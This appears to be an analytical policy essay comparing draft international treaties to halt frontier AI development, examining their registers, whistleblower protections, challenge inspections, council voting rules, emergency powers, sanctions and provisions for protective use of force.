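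The history of the atomic bomb also shows that withholding a single result can matter. Mark and Scher recount how the physicist Leo Szilard and others kept some of their findings out of journals from 1940, including the finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But Szilard's colleagues were a small group who agreed to keep quiet because they feared Nazi Germany, while many AI researchers do not share MIRI's view of the danger.

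The scarcity of nuclear material reinforced nuclear secrecy, since a person who knows how a bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium to build one. An AI researcher can test many ideas on a few chips, and much of the knowledge is already public. The nuclear law is also American and enforced by American officials, while Article IX would bring in foreign interviewers and auditors. The precedent is therefore evidence that a state can classify privately produced research, but much weaker evidence that an international ban on AI research would work.

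Encryption is a closer match because, like AI, it involves software that academics study and companies sell. MIRI cites the American rules that treated encryption as a munition and held back its private development until 1996. The computer scientist Daniel Bernstein challenged those rules, arguing that they prevented him from teaching or publishing an encryption method he had invented. Mark and Scher report that a district court accepted his software as a form of speech, although the case set no binding precedent. MIRI says the controls slowed the spread of encryption, but they ended despite the government's argument that national security was at stake.

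MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for monitoring individuals. The United States and other countries set up the centre, which began work in 1994, to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work when many might otherwise have sold their skills to states seeking nuclear weapons. It shows that governments can keep in touch with a large group of specialists for security reasons. However, the centre gave scientists good reason to take part by offering them work and contact with foreign colleagues, whereas Article IX would subject researchers to monitoring whether or not they gained anything from it.

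A similar employment programme might persuade AI researchers to cooperate, especially those who lost their jobs to the ban. The book draft lets governments make voluntary contributions to AI safety research, which could employ some of them. But Article IX makes only the penalties compulsory, and MIRI mentions paid alternatives only in its notes. The programme would also have to compete with any government or company willing to pay a leading AI researcher to work in secret.

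## How would the drafts look for hidden violations?

Registers, meters and resident inspectors cover only declared chips and researchers. A government that wanted to break the treaty would leave its secret site off the register, and a company might do the same without its government's knowledge. The drafts therefore add other sources of information, including intelligence services, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Article X of each of MIRI's texts has the most detailed rules.

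### What states can see from outside

National technical means are a state's own ways of watching another state from a distance. MIRI includes satellites, aircraft, thermal images, intercepted signals and cyber capabilities. Its book draft forbids member states from interfering with one another's technical means or deliberately concealing things from them. MIRI explains in its notes that it did not want to require any state to spy, because states that feared superintelligence would do so anyway. But the article says each state "shall use" the means at its disposal, which could be read strictly as a requirement to spy.

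MIRI took this language from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It suits satellites, which a government can easily leave alone, but it fits cyber operations badly. A company that protects its data centre against hackers also obstructs foreign intelligence agencies trying to get in. The draft protects only technical means that respect international law, which probably excludes many break-ins, but MIRI does not specify which ones. Companies also encrypt data for ordinary commercial reasons, and a suspicious rival might call that deliberate concealment.

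AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, compares past treaties and finds clauses on monitoring by technical means, such as spy satellites, mainly in bilateral ones. Most members of a treaty open to every state would have no spy satellites and would depend on what a few powers chose to tell them.

The ISIA would have an Information Consolidation division to receive intelligence from governments and keep it secure. MIRI suggests borrowing the "third party rule" of intelligence agencies, under which the recipient of a secret may not pass it on without the supplier's permission. Governments would share more under this rule, but council members might then have to vote on an inspection without seeing the evidence for it.

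The November agreement keeps the division but requires the CTB to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A country that told the CTB about a secret Chinese data centre would also be telling Beijing, which could work out how that country had found the site. Countries with evidence against China would probably take it to Washington instead, and those with evidence against the United States would have reason to go to Beijing. The CTB could end up with little intelligence about the two countries that matter most.

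Both texts encourage, but do not require, member states to help one another monitor non-members. Intelligence is especially important for this because a state outside the treaty has no duty to admit inspectors.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Satellites reveal little about what happens inside a military building. MIRI hopes that some people working on a secret project would fear superintelligence themselves and report the project, if they could do so safely. The risk of being reported might also deter a government from starting one, since it would have to trust everyone involved.

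The book draft protects anyone who in good faith gives the ISIA or a member state credible information about an actual or planned violation. It covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. The ISIA must provide secure reporting channels that allow anonymity, and governments must set up national channels that work with them.

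Member states would have to prevent retaliation against whistleblowers, including dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, imprisonment and visa cancellation. Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements would not apply to protected reports, so an AI company could not sue a former employee for making one. Mistreating a whistleblower or revealing a protected identity without authorisation would violate the treaty.

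These rules would help most against companies. A government with a secret project is already breaking the treaty, so the rules would hardly stop it from jailing the engineer who exposed it. The draft therefore requires member states to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, provide travel documents and coordinate safe transit. This protection still depends on the engineer leaving the country or at least reaching a foreign embassy.

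MIRI cites two American precedents for asylum. A 1949 law allowed up to a hundred defectors a year to settle in the United States with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The Refugee Convention of 1951 might need to be amended or supplemented, because it protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" and may not cover whistleblowing about AI. MIRI also considered paying whistleblowers but did not require it, since a government might object to other states paying its citizens to betray it.

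Groups that are not seeking a halt are also interested in whistleblowers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to verify what developers do, along with audits, software and hardware. Protected employees could also confirm their employer's claims, which would help honest companies.

National law would have to make the protection work in practice, and it has gaps. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) points out that many people in the American AI industry are not US citizens, so an employer can retaliate through their visa sponsorship. Courts cannot always intervene before the harm is done, even when the retaliation is illegal. MIRI's ban on visa cancellation addresses part of this problem. The guide also recommends remedies for retaliation and notices that tell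 employees their rights. Article X includes no individual right to compensation or reinstatement and no duty to inform staff, so national legislators would have to add them. They could start from the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from which MIRI adapted its definition of AI. AIWI describes the Act as the first federal bill written specifically for insiders at frontier AI companies.

The November agreement repeats the book draft's protections for whistleblowers, but its rule on sharing information undermines them. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret government project to the CTB, the CTB would have to pass the report to the Chinese government. It could remove the engineer's name, since it must protect whistleblowers' identities, but if only a dozen people knew about the project, the details might be enough to identify the source. An American engineer would face the same risk from the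 US government. The agreement also protects engineers who report directly to the other country's government, though their own government would probably treat this as espionage.

### How a challenge inspection would work

A tip or a satellite picture can raise a suspicion, but somebody usually has to visit the site to settle it. The book draft has the following procedure:

1. A member state requests an inspection, or the Information Consolidation division presents its own analysis to the Executive Council. Either way, there must be credible information about dangerous AI activities.
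2. The council can ask for more information, drop the matter or propose an inspection, which a majority of its members must approve.
3. The country where the site is located must give access within 24 hours of the ISIA's call.
4. During those 24 hours, officials from the ISIA or a member state may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it.
5. ISIA officials carry out the inspection. Both the inspected state and the state that called for the inspection must have approved them.
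6. The inspectors protect the host's secrets and give the council only the information that is relevant to the treaty.

The ISIA's council would have 15 members, so eight votes would be enough to approve an inspection. No member would have a veto, so the United States could not block an inspection of an American site by voting against it.

The inspected state could, however, object to the inspectors. The ISIA is supposed to work with governments on lists of approved inspectors, which would prevent delays if every government had accepted some names in advance. MIRI's draft has no rule for a government that rejects everyone. It is also unclear who besides the inspected state must approve the team when the council acts on the division's analysis, because no state has called for the inspection in that case.

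The search of departing people and vehicles is meant to stop the host from removing evidence. It would work best for large clusters, since a truckload of servers is hard to hide. But officials can only search people once they are at the site, and the draft does not explicitly require the host to let them reach its perimeter before the 24 hours are over. The host could also transmit or delete data without moving any hardware. A challenge inspection is therefore more likely to find undeclared chips than to establish what they have computed. Finding the chips might be enough, since even an idle undeclared cluster would be a violation.

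The article does not specify how long inspectors may stay or whether they may open machines and read files. A host could meet the 24-hour deadline and then dispute the inspectors' access to each locked room.

A country would have to accept at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless a majority of the council changed the limit. That is far too few inspections to search a large country. Estimates of the number of smuggled chips in China alone are uncertain by up to the equivalent of 9,000 clusters of 100 H100s, and visiting that many sites at 20 a year would take 450 years. Inspectors would need precise tips, because each false alarm would use up one of the year's inspections.

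The number of inspections could still be hard to negotiate. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, so inspections would have provided assurance, but they would also have created an opportunity for spying. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left underground tests legal. MIRI's limit is nearly three times what Washington asked for, and the inspectors would visit data centres that might hold military or commercial secrets.

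### Could the United States or China block an inspection of itself?

Under the November agreement, either the United States or China could block a challenge inspection. Each inspection requires the consensus of the Executive Council, which initially consists of those two countries, and the text does not exclude a member from decisions about its own territory. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Nevada, or one in an ally's territory. A country outside the council, such as Brazil, could not block an inspection that both members wanted, but any country that later joined the council would gain the same veto.

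The veto applies to suspected sites that are missing from the register, which are the main reason for challenge inspections. It does not affect routine checks at declared sites, where the agreement gives both powers a part in the monitoring.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on reaching their own conclusions, so each would run its own verification effort, based on its existing intelligence services, and receive all the CTB's information. The two countries would also interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and station inspectors at supervised training runs. None of this would give either country's officials a right to enter an undeclared building in the other.

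If a government refused an inspection, the accuser would suspect that it had something to hide, but the government might only be protecting an unrelated military secret. The accuser would then have to judge from intelligence alone, and Article XII of the agreement allows a state with credible evidence to act against a forbidden project, by force as a last resort. Inspections could prevent such a conflict by showing that a suspicion was false, but the power to refuse them makes them unavailable in the most dangerous disputes.

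The November text also no longer requires inspectors to be international officials, as long as the inspected and requesting states accept them. AMC Insights finds that bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, whereas 47.4 percent of multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution. National inspectors therefore suit a bargain between Washington and Beijing. AMC Insights also argues that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated, which favours the book draft's international inspectors for other members.

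### The chemical-weapons precedent

MIRI modelled its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the convention's voting rule. According to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a challenge inspection under the convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of that organisation's Executive Council votes to block it. The council has 41 members, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2021), so blocking an inspection takes at least 31 votes.

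| Text | What the council votes on | Votes needed | Can the accused state stop the inspection by its vote alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Blocking the inspection | 31 of 41 | No |
| Book draft, MIRI | Approving the inspection | 8 of 15 | No |
| November agreement, Scher and colleagues | Approving the inspection | Both the United States and China | Yes, if it is one of those two |

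Under MIRI's book draft, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against an inspection, whereas under the convention it helps the inspection proceed. Many governments would prefer to abstain in a quarrel between great powers, so inspections would be harder to start under the draft. This is odd, because MIRI believes that the treaty must catch the first violation. Making inspections harder to start protects members from harassment, but the limit of 20 inspections a year already provides some of that protection.

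Even with its easier rule, the convention went more than two decades without a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers such a request after the April 2018 attack on the town of Douma, which killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging states to set a precedent.

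One likely reason is that the OPCW had less confrontational options. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the OPCW used informal clarifications, technical assistance missions and council decisions with specific targets to deal with states that fell short of their obligations. The OPCW can also investigate alleged chemical attacks. The International Peace Institute (2017) reports that the OPCW can send investigators in under 24 hours, and that its director-general can start an investigation in some serious cases.

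The political risks probably also discouraged governments from requesting challenge inspections. A state that requests one publicly accuses another government of cheating and may have to reveal how it knows. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused may demand an inspection in return. MIRI's book draft reduces these risks because the Information Consolidation division can bring a case to the council without any state making the accusation.

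Article XI of the MIRI draft also provides a milder first step. A state can ask another to explain something suspicious, and the other must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days. The convention allows ten days. But a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in 12 days, so waiting five days for an answer might use up nearly half of the time available. A state can skip this step and request an inspection at once.

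The long disuse of the chemical procedure is more worrying for an AI treaty than for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A chemical attack leaves victims, whose injuries give investigators a reason to act and evidence to examine. A secret training run harms nobody while under way, and MIRI fears that the first visible harm could come too late for anyone to respond. Inspectors would have to act on suspicion, which governments were unwilling to do under the convention. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some chemical violations, but nobody can measure that effect.

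### Customs records, hotlines and remote permission

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, governments would trace hardware through customs and financial data, and look for data centres using satellites, infrared images and records of energy use. They could also carry out routine or challenge inspections. *International Agreements on AI Safety* ranks customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing, inspections and then monitoring devices in the hardware.

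The easiest methods in this ranking also provide the least direct evidence. Customs records show that somebody imported chips, and a satellite may show a building that uses a lot of power, but an inspector can see whether the chips are inside. Customs records would also miss chips made and used in the same country. A government could start with the easier methods and send inspectors where it found discrepancies, for instance where a company had bought far more chips than its known data centres contained.

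The treaty's sponsors tentatively suggest that an international institution carry out the inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. Their proposal has no rule on who would authorise a challenge inspection or how quickly the host must admit the team. It also does not protect whistleblowers, although the paper separately recommends letting citizens report harm caused by AI.

Miotti's 2023 treaty has no challenge inspections and no clause on national technical means. Foreign investigators would get access only after states had negotiated it. States would have to investigate credible threats and report suspected developers of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can veto any resolution. The treaty would set up a hotline between national leaders and require developers to report suspected violations through a similar channel, whereas MIRI's draft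 would protect people who choose to report.

Miotti's protection for whistleblowers is narrower. The treaty defines a whistleblower as someone who informs either the state where the dangerous work is happening or a trusted international agency. An engineer on a secret government project would therefore have no protection for telling a foreign government, and the proposed agency does not exist yet. The treaty promises "appropriate protections" but does not mention asylum or non-disclosure agreements.

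*A Narrow Path* would leave much of the searching to national regulators. They could use ControlAI's proposed compute licences for data centres and cloud companies to find a company hiding a project from its own government. If a government were hiding its own project, it would control the regulator, so other states would need international inspectors or their own intelligence to find it.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would make hidden chips less useful. Hardware in a cluster capable of more than 10^18 operations a second would need regular permission from a remote "governor". A secret site would lose the use of its chips when the permission ran out, even if nobody knew where it was. Software updates could add some of these controls to existing chips, but Aguirre thinks a robust version needs new generations of hardware. Until those replaced the old chips, other states would still have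 to search for hidden clusters.

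## What powers would the international body have, and who would control it?

An international body might have four kinds of power: to collect information, to change the rules, to stop an activity and to punish a violator. Only MIRI's two texts cover all four powers in detail, and they put very different groups of states in charge.

### A council of fifteen

MIRI's book draft creates an agency with three parts, modelled on the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. The first is a Conference in which every member state has one vote. It meets at least once a year, sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the council's members. It also approves the treaty's annexes, which would contain much of the detail, including the precise definition of an AI chip. But it can adopt only what the council has recommended.

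The Executive Council has 15 members. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France), and states from different regions hold the other ten for two-year terms. Most decisions need a simple majority. The five permanent members therefore lack the veto they have in the Security Council, and in a full meeting they could not win a vote by themselves.

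The Technical Secretariat does the daily work. The council appoints its director-general for four years by a two-thirds vote, can renew the appointment once, and can dismiss the director-general by the same majority. MIRI acknowledges that this design gives the secretariat a lot of power, but it wants technical experts to be able to act quickly.

### A council of two

Scher and colleagues dropped the Conference from the November agreement. Its Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, which must both agree before it can act. Either can also veto a CTB decision. The CTB mostly coordinates inspectors supplied by the member states. The two countries pay its whole budget and must agree on both the budget and a director-general, so either could leave the CTB without money or a head.

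The council may invite other states to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote. The book draft lets any member state block an amendment by rejecting it, whereas under the November agreement an amendment takes effect for everyone once the council agrees. South Korea, for example, could recommend changes but could not block them. If it objected to an amendment, it could only leave, after giving 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable all its registered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, which would be a severe penalty for a country with a large chip industry.

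Both bodies would collect most of their information through the inspections, registers and intelligence reports described in earlier sections. They could also test any model from a declared training run, mainly to check whether the compute limits were still low enough. Under Article XIII of both texts, other states may receive a summary of the results but cannot access a model they did not train unless its owner agrees. This conflicts with Article X of the November agreement, which requires the CTB to withhold nothing from the United States and China and could cover a saved copy of a model. The text does not settle which article prevails.

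The director-general may publish detailed information if this could reduce the risk of human extinction. This power is useful against a government that wants to suppress a finding, but under the November agreement that government could veto publication if it sat on the council.

### Changing the rules for thirty days

Both texts let the director-general immediately change the compute limits, the size at which chips count as a covered cluster, and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.

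Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed for a given capability about sevenfold. If somebody discovered a comparable improvement, the director-general could offset it by lowering the ceiling on training from 10^24 to about 1.4×10^23 FLOP. The limit on unregistered chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to about two. The new chip limit would be much harder to enforce, because it could lapse after 30 days and governments update their registers only every 90 days, so it might end before any newly covered cluster was registered.

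Under the book draft, the council first tries to reach consensus. If it can't within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could keep the lower limits in force worldwide. A government with a large AI industry might object to being bound by so few votes.

Under the November agreement, the United States and China must both approve a lower ceiling on computation. If Chinese developers had discovered a method that produced a much more capable model with the same amount of computation, and China refused to approve the lower ceiling, the old one would return after 30 days. But the United States could veto adding the method to the whitelist of permitted techniques, and nobody could then use it in a supervised run. The vetoes therefore make it hard to tighten or loosen the rules.

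Neither text prohibits the director-general from reissuing a change when it lapses, so a temporary power could become permanent. It is also unclear whether a veto under the November agreement takes effect during the 30 days. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the CTB's quick decisions are subject to a veto, so the emergency power might last only until Washington or Beijing objected.

### Weaker bodies in the other drafts

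Miotti's 2023 treaty enters into force 60 days after a second state has ratified it, so two small countries could bring it into force. Its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, but the treaty has no voting rule for these meetings. Members also promise to negotiate the creation of an agency, which would later take over adjusting the limits.

That agency would also do its own research on controlling very powerful AI, so it would be judging its own work when it decided whether to lift the ban. The idea resembles the Multinational AGI Consortium that Miotti and Wasil had proposed a month earlier, a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Only the consortium could develop AI above the upper limit, and it would regulate less powerful systems or certify the regulators that did. It would also set up emergency systems that let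 world leaders quickly halt AI development anywhere. An organisation with both a monopoly on the most powerful AI and authority over everyone else's would need very strong outside control. MIRI's agencies would be less dangerous in this respect because they would not build frontier AI themselves.

*A Narrow Path* would not set up its international institutions until Phase 1, so during Phase 0 nobody would have authority over a government that broke the rules. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, each AI safety institute in the network would depend on its own government to order a pause, and that government might also control the institute's funding. The agency Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* would have the narrower task of setting limits on computation.

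| Draft | Who collects information | Who changes the rules | Who can stop an activity | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap treaty, Miotti | Governments, later an agency | Yearly conference, later the agency | Each government | No joint penalties |
| *A Narrow Path*, Phase 0 | National regulators | National governments | National regulators | National authorities |
| Keep the Future Human | The agency, from reports on computation | The agency, with signatory states | National authorities; later, controls in the chips | National authorities |
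| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | AI safety institutes and governments | Institutes, which choose the compute threshold | Governments, after an institute's finding | Governments |
| Book draft, MIRI | The ISIA | Director-general for 30 days, then a council majority | The ISIA | Council majority; any member under Article XII |
| November agreement, Scher and colleagues | The CTB, the United States and China | Director-general for 30 days, then both powers | The CTB, unless either power vetoes | Both powers together; any member under Article XII |

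### From an inspector's report to sanctions

Suppose an inspector at a declared data centre notices that 1,000 H100s have begun a banned training run that would take 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Under the book draft, the inspector reports to the ISIA, which can order a pause or, if it cannot verify what the chips are doing, require the owner to switch them off. The host government must also halt the run. If a company started it without permission, the government would probably comply, and the run could be stopped within hours.

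If the run belongs to the government itself, the government may refuse, and the inspectors cannot force it to comply. Another member state can then demand an explanation, which is due within five days, and take the matter to the council if it is not satisfied. The council can ask the secretariat for more evidence and hold closed technical sessions. Article XI sets no deadline for the council's decision. If the 24-hour limit on seeking consensus applies here too, the council could vote about a week after the inspector's report, with several days of the run remaining.

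A larger site could finish the run before the accused government even has to acknowledge the question. With 10,000 H100s, the run takes 28 hours, and the government has 36 hours to reply with an acknowledgement. MIRI hopes the deadlines are short enough that states will wait for a ruling before acting alone, but concedes that the five-day period may have to be shortened. Even one day would be too long for the largest data centres, so stopping a run there would depend on the host complying or on equipment that can cut the power remotely.

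If a majority of the council finds a violation, it can:

- require more monitoring or restrict the state's AI activities
- require the state to give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend that members take "Protective Actions", which can include force

The council has no troops and no control over trade, so its members would have to carry out any sanctions. MIRI suggests the council could also bring serious cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, as the chemical-weapons organisation can. The list of measures does not include deleting a model that the violator has already trained, but the measures are only examples, so the council could probably order deletion. Taking away the hardware would not be enough if someone had copied the model to another country.

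Under the November agreement, the CTB would send the same report to Washington and Beijing. If the data centre were in Brazil, the two governments could quickly agree on sanctions, and Brazil would have no vote. If it were in China, the Chinese government could veto the CTB's order to pause the run, block a challenge inspection, and stop the Executive Council from finding a violation. The council also controls remote deactivation, so China would have to consent to disabling its own chips. The United States could still impose sanctions alone, and then turn to Article XII.

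Sanctions might not work against a determined government. MIRI itself mentions North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a weapon in 2006 and continued its programme despite the Security Council's sanctions.

### When could a state use force?

Article XII of both texts lets a member state take Protective Actions without the council's permission. The state needs credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. The target can be another member, a state that never joined or a private group. Permitted measures include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware or supporting facilities.

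A state should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before using force, but it may skip these steps in an emergency. In the example of the 28-hour run, a foreign government could therefore claim a right to attack as soon as it learned of the inspector's report.

This power applies even when unauthorised training above the limits has a harmless purpose. The hospital consortium from the earlier example would count as trying to build superintelligence if training its adapted model took slightly more than 10^23 FLOP. A strike on the hospitals would still be illegal under Article XII, which requires force to be necessary and proportionate. But the state using force decides whether it meets both conditions, and the council reviews the action only afterwards.

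The article also requires the attacker to avoid harming civilians where practical, "subject to mission requirements". The attacker may not seize territory, change the regime or take resources. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement that identifies its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The action must end when the international body certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the violator has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

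Members also promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action or treat it as aggression. Governments would probably find this promise very hard to keep if foreign missiles hit a data centre on their soil, and states outside the treaty would not have made it. To justify these actions, MIRI relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which concerns self-defence against an armed attack, but lawyers disagree about how far it allows a state to strike first.

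If the council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same penalties as for any other violation. Under the book draft, a majority could in principle censure an American strike. Under the November agreement, the United States could block the finding, so the review would restrain other members but not the two strongest.

MIRI argues that states already act this way without a treaty's permission. Its examples include Stuxnet, a computer program reportedly made by the United States and Israel that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it failed to cooperate with UN weapons inspectors. MIRI thinks an explicit rule would deter violators more effectively and give states a standard for condemning abuse.

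The rule could also make attacks easier to justify. "Credible evidence" is not defined, and governments can be wrong about secret weapons programmes, as the United States and its allies were when they invaded Iraq in 2003. Under the book draft, a state could reduce this risk by getting the ISIA's findings before acting. Under the November agreement, where the United States and China can each block inspections of their own sites, a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers.

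### Who should be in control?

Governments would have to trust a central agency. MIRI expects some to doubt that the agency would be independent of its most powerful member, and others to find it politically impossible to hand over so much authority. MIRI's alternative is to centralise only the definition of the limits and let states arrange verification and enforcement themselves. Another option is to set a different procedure for each kind of rule, so that the agency could quickly update a technical definition but would need wider consent to lower a compute limit. This would address the objection to the director-general's emergency powers without slowing every decision.

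Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond faster and that their arrangement lets each of the two powers keep as much autonomy as possible. They cite the American-Soviet missile treaties, in which the parties verified each other's compliance. In those treaties, however, each side that accepted inspections also had a say in the rules. Under the November agreement, every member would be subject to inspections, but only the two powers would make the decisions.

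Many countries have accepted unequal treaties before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, although it lets only five of them keep nuclear weapons. But its inspectors answer to a Board of Governors with members from eight regions, so states without nuclear weapons help supervise inspections. Scher and colleagues say their council emulates this board, but the comparison fits the book draft much better.

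The proposal leaves room for more council members, particularly states with military power, economic weight or special leverage over AI. The Netherlands, the home of ASML, might qualify. Each new member would receive a veto, so expanding the council would make it fairer but also slower and easier to block. Majority voting would avoid this, but the United States and China would lose the vetoes meant to persuade them to join.

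The choice of council would affect the punishment of those two powers less than their formal voting rights suggest. Fifteen states could vote to condemn China, but they could not make it surrender its chips. The choice would matter much more to other countries. A Brazilian or Indian government could appeal to the other members of a broad council, whereas under the November agreement it would face the two governments that had accused it.

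Scher and colleagues also respond to the objection that their plan could enable authoritarian rule. They accept that someone could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but they consider the present course more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. As safeguards, they propose multilateral controls, narrowly defined authority and transparency. Their comparison is a reason to prefer the agreement to an unrestricted race, but it does not help to choose between a two-state council and a broader one. The two-state council also provides rather little of the multilateral control they recommend.

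*AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes to give more parties the power to stop AI work. An international organisation would hold most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities and coordinate safe AI development there. It could halt dangerous work by cutting off access to its chips and models. States could also monitor the work and intervene, usually through collective off-switches but alone in extreme cases. The aim is to prevent anyone, including the organisation, from gaining tyrannical power. Unlike MIRI's texts, this plan lets frontier development continue under supervision, so the organisation would have far more valuable technology to protect or misuse.

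Some of MIRI's suggestions for discouraging withdrawal could have a similar effect. The United States and China could install off-switches in each other's data centres, or new chips could need regular approval from several states. Governments could also move important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty. This would give the host countries influence even if they had no vote on the council. With shared off-switches, however, one government could shut down another's hospitals or banks by mistake, or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Requiring several states to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger but give a violator more time to finish a banned run.

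## Could the monitoring be set up in time and keep working as AI improves?

Under both of MIRI's texts, governments have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find every covered cluster, move the chips into declared facilities and register them. The international body would have to be working well before that deadline, because its staff would oversee the moves and check the registers.

Nuclear inspections had an easier start than AI monitoring would, because the International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, was already more than ten years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the job of inspecting member states. MIRI points out that no such body exists for AI and that an AI treaty would have to create one. The nuclear agency has had decades to build its current system, which monitors over 700 declared facilities using more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and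 other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

### What has to happen in 120 days

The first problem could be finding space for the chips. MIRI thinks officials could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but concedes that moving chips from smaller sites could take longer because the shared facilities might need more capacity. Four months is very little time to extend a data centre, and Article V has no exception for a government that has found its chips but lacks room for them. The government could declare the existing buildings first and move the chips later, but inspectors would then have many more sites to watch.

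Each move also needs 14 days' notice, so a government would have to announce the last one by day 106. Under the November agreement, the CTB must approve each move as well, which it could hardly do without staff.

The CTB would also need to publish a whitelist of techniques, since supervised runs may use only listed ones. Until it had done so, and American and Chinese inspectors were available to approve runs, all training above 10^22 FLOP would in effect be illegal. This would not harm safety, but it could delay medical projects for months. Governments would still have to write the annexes, including the precise definition of an AI chip, which determines what goes on the register.

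Governments could do much of this work before the 120 days began, since treaties can take years to conclude. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START I intermittently for nine years before signing it in 1991, and it entered into force only in 1994. Scher and colleagues list preparations that need no treaty, such as tracking chips, sharing the locations of large data centres and running pilot inspections with satellite data. They also want intelligence services to estimate how many chips other countries have before an agreement takes effect. If governments have done all this, the deadline looks achievable for large sites, but it looks unrealistic if they start from nothing.

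### Should monitoring or limits come first?

Appendix C of the November report describes how the United States and China could reach the full agreement gradually. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

| Stage | What governments do | Can developers still train above 10^24 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaders promise not to be first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections; officials start tracking chips and research | Yes |
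| 2 | The two countries open secure channels, give notice of large training runs and exchange yearly confidential reports on important AI systems | Yes |
| 3 | They negotiate the ban and test ways to verify chip use | Yes, during the negotiations |
| 4 | The agreement takes effect | No |
| 5 | Researchers work on alignment, while governments prepare for misuse, unemployment and concentrated power | No |
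| 6 | The world applies these solutions and builds superintelligence safely | Only with the safeguards from stage 5 |

The reports in stage 2 would include each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres. They would leave out model parameters and algorithms. Each country would therefore have an early list of systems and data centres to compare with its own intelligence. In stage 3, inspectors could find out which methods worked before anyone depended on them.

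However, AI development would continue through the first three stages, and Appendix C sets no dates for them. Suppose they took three years. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI assumes, a run of 10^24 FLOP could then train a model that takes 2.7×10^25 FLOP today. MIRI cites an estimate that only about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The negotiators could compensate by lowering the ceiling from 10^24 to about 3.7×10^22 FLOP, but monitoring would then have to cover much smaller clusters.

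Delay could also make chips harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them once they appreciate AI's strategic importance. This argument against waiting applies to their own staged route, which they include because they see no political support for the full agreement today.

*A Narrow Path* would have countries pass national laws limiting AI development in Phase 0 and set up international institutions only in Phase 1. No country would have to wait for a global inspection system before restricting its own companies. But a country that acted first would have little assurance that its rivals were doing the same, and its companies would probably demand that assurance.

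Aguirre's example in Keep the Future Human also begins in one country. The US government would ask companies not to start any training run above 10^27 FLOP, urge other countries to do the same, and warn that it might lift the pause if those countries refused. The request would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which limits the size of the third group. American oversight and licensing would follow the request within about a year.

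Aguirre's example limit of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, which makes it much easier to monitor at the start. Even a site with 100,000 H100s would need almost four months to reach it, and governments already know where most sites of that size are. But developers could go on building models far larger than MIRI considers safe.

### How better algorithms shrink a safe cluster

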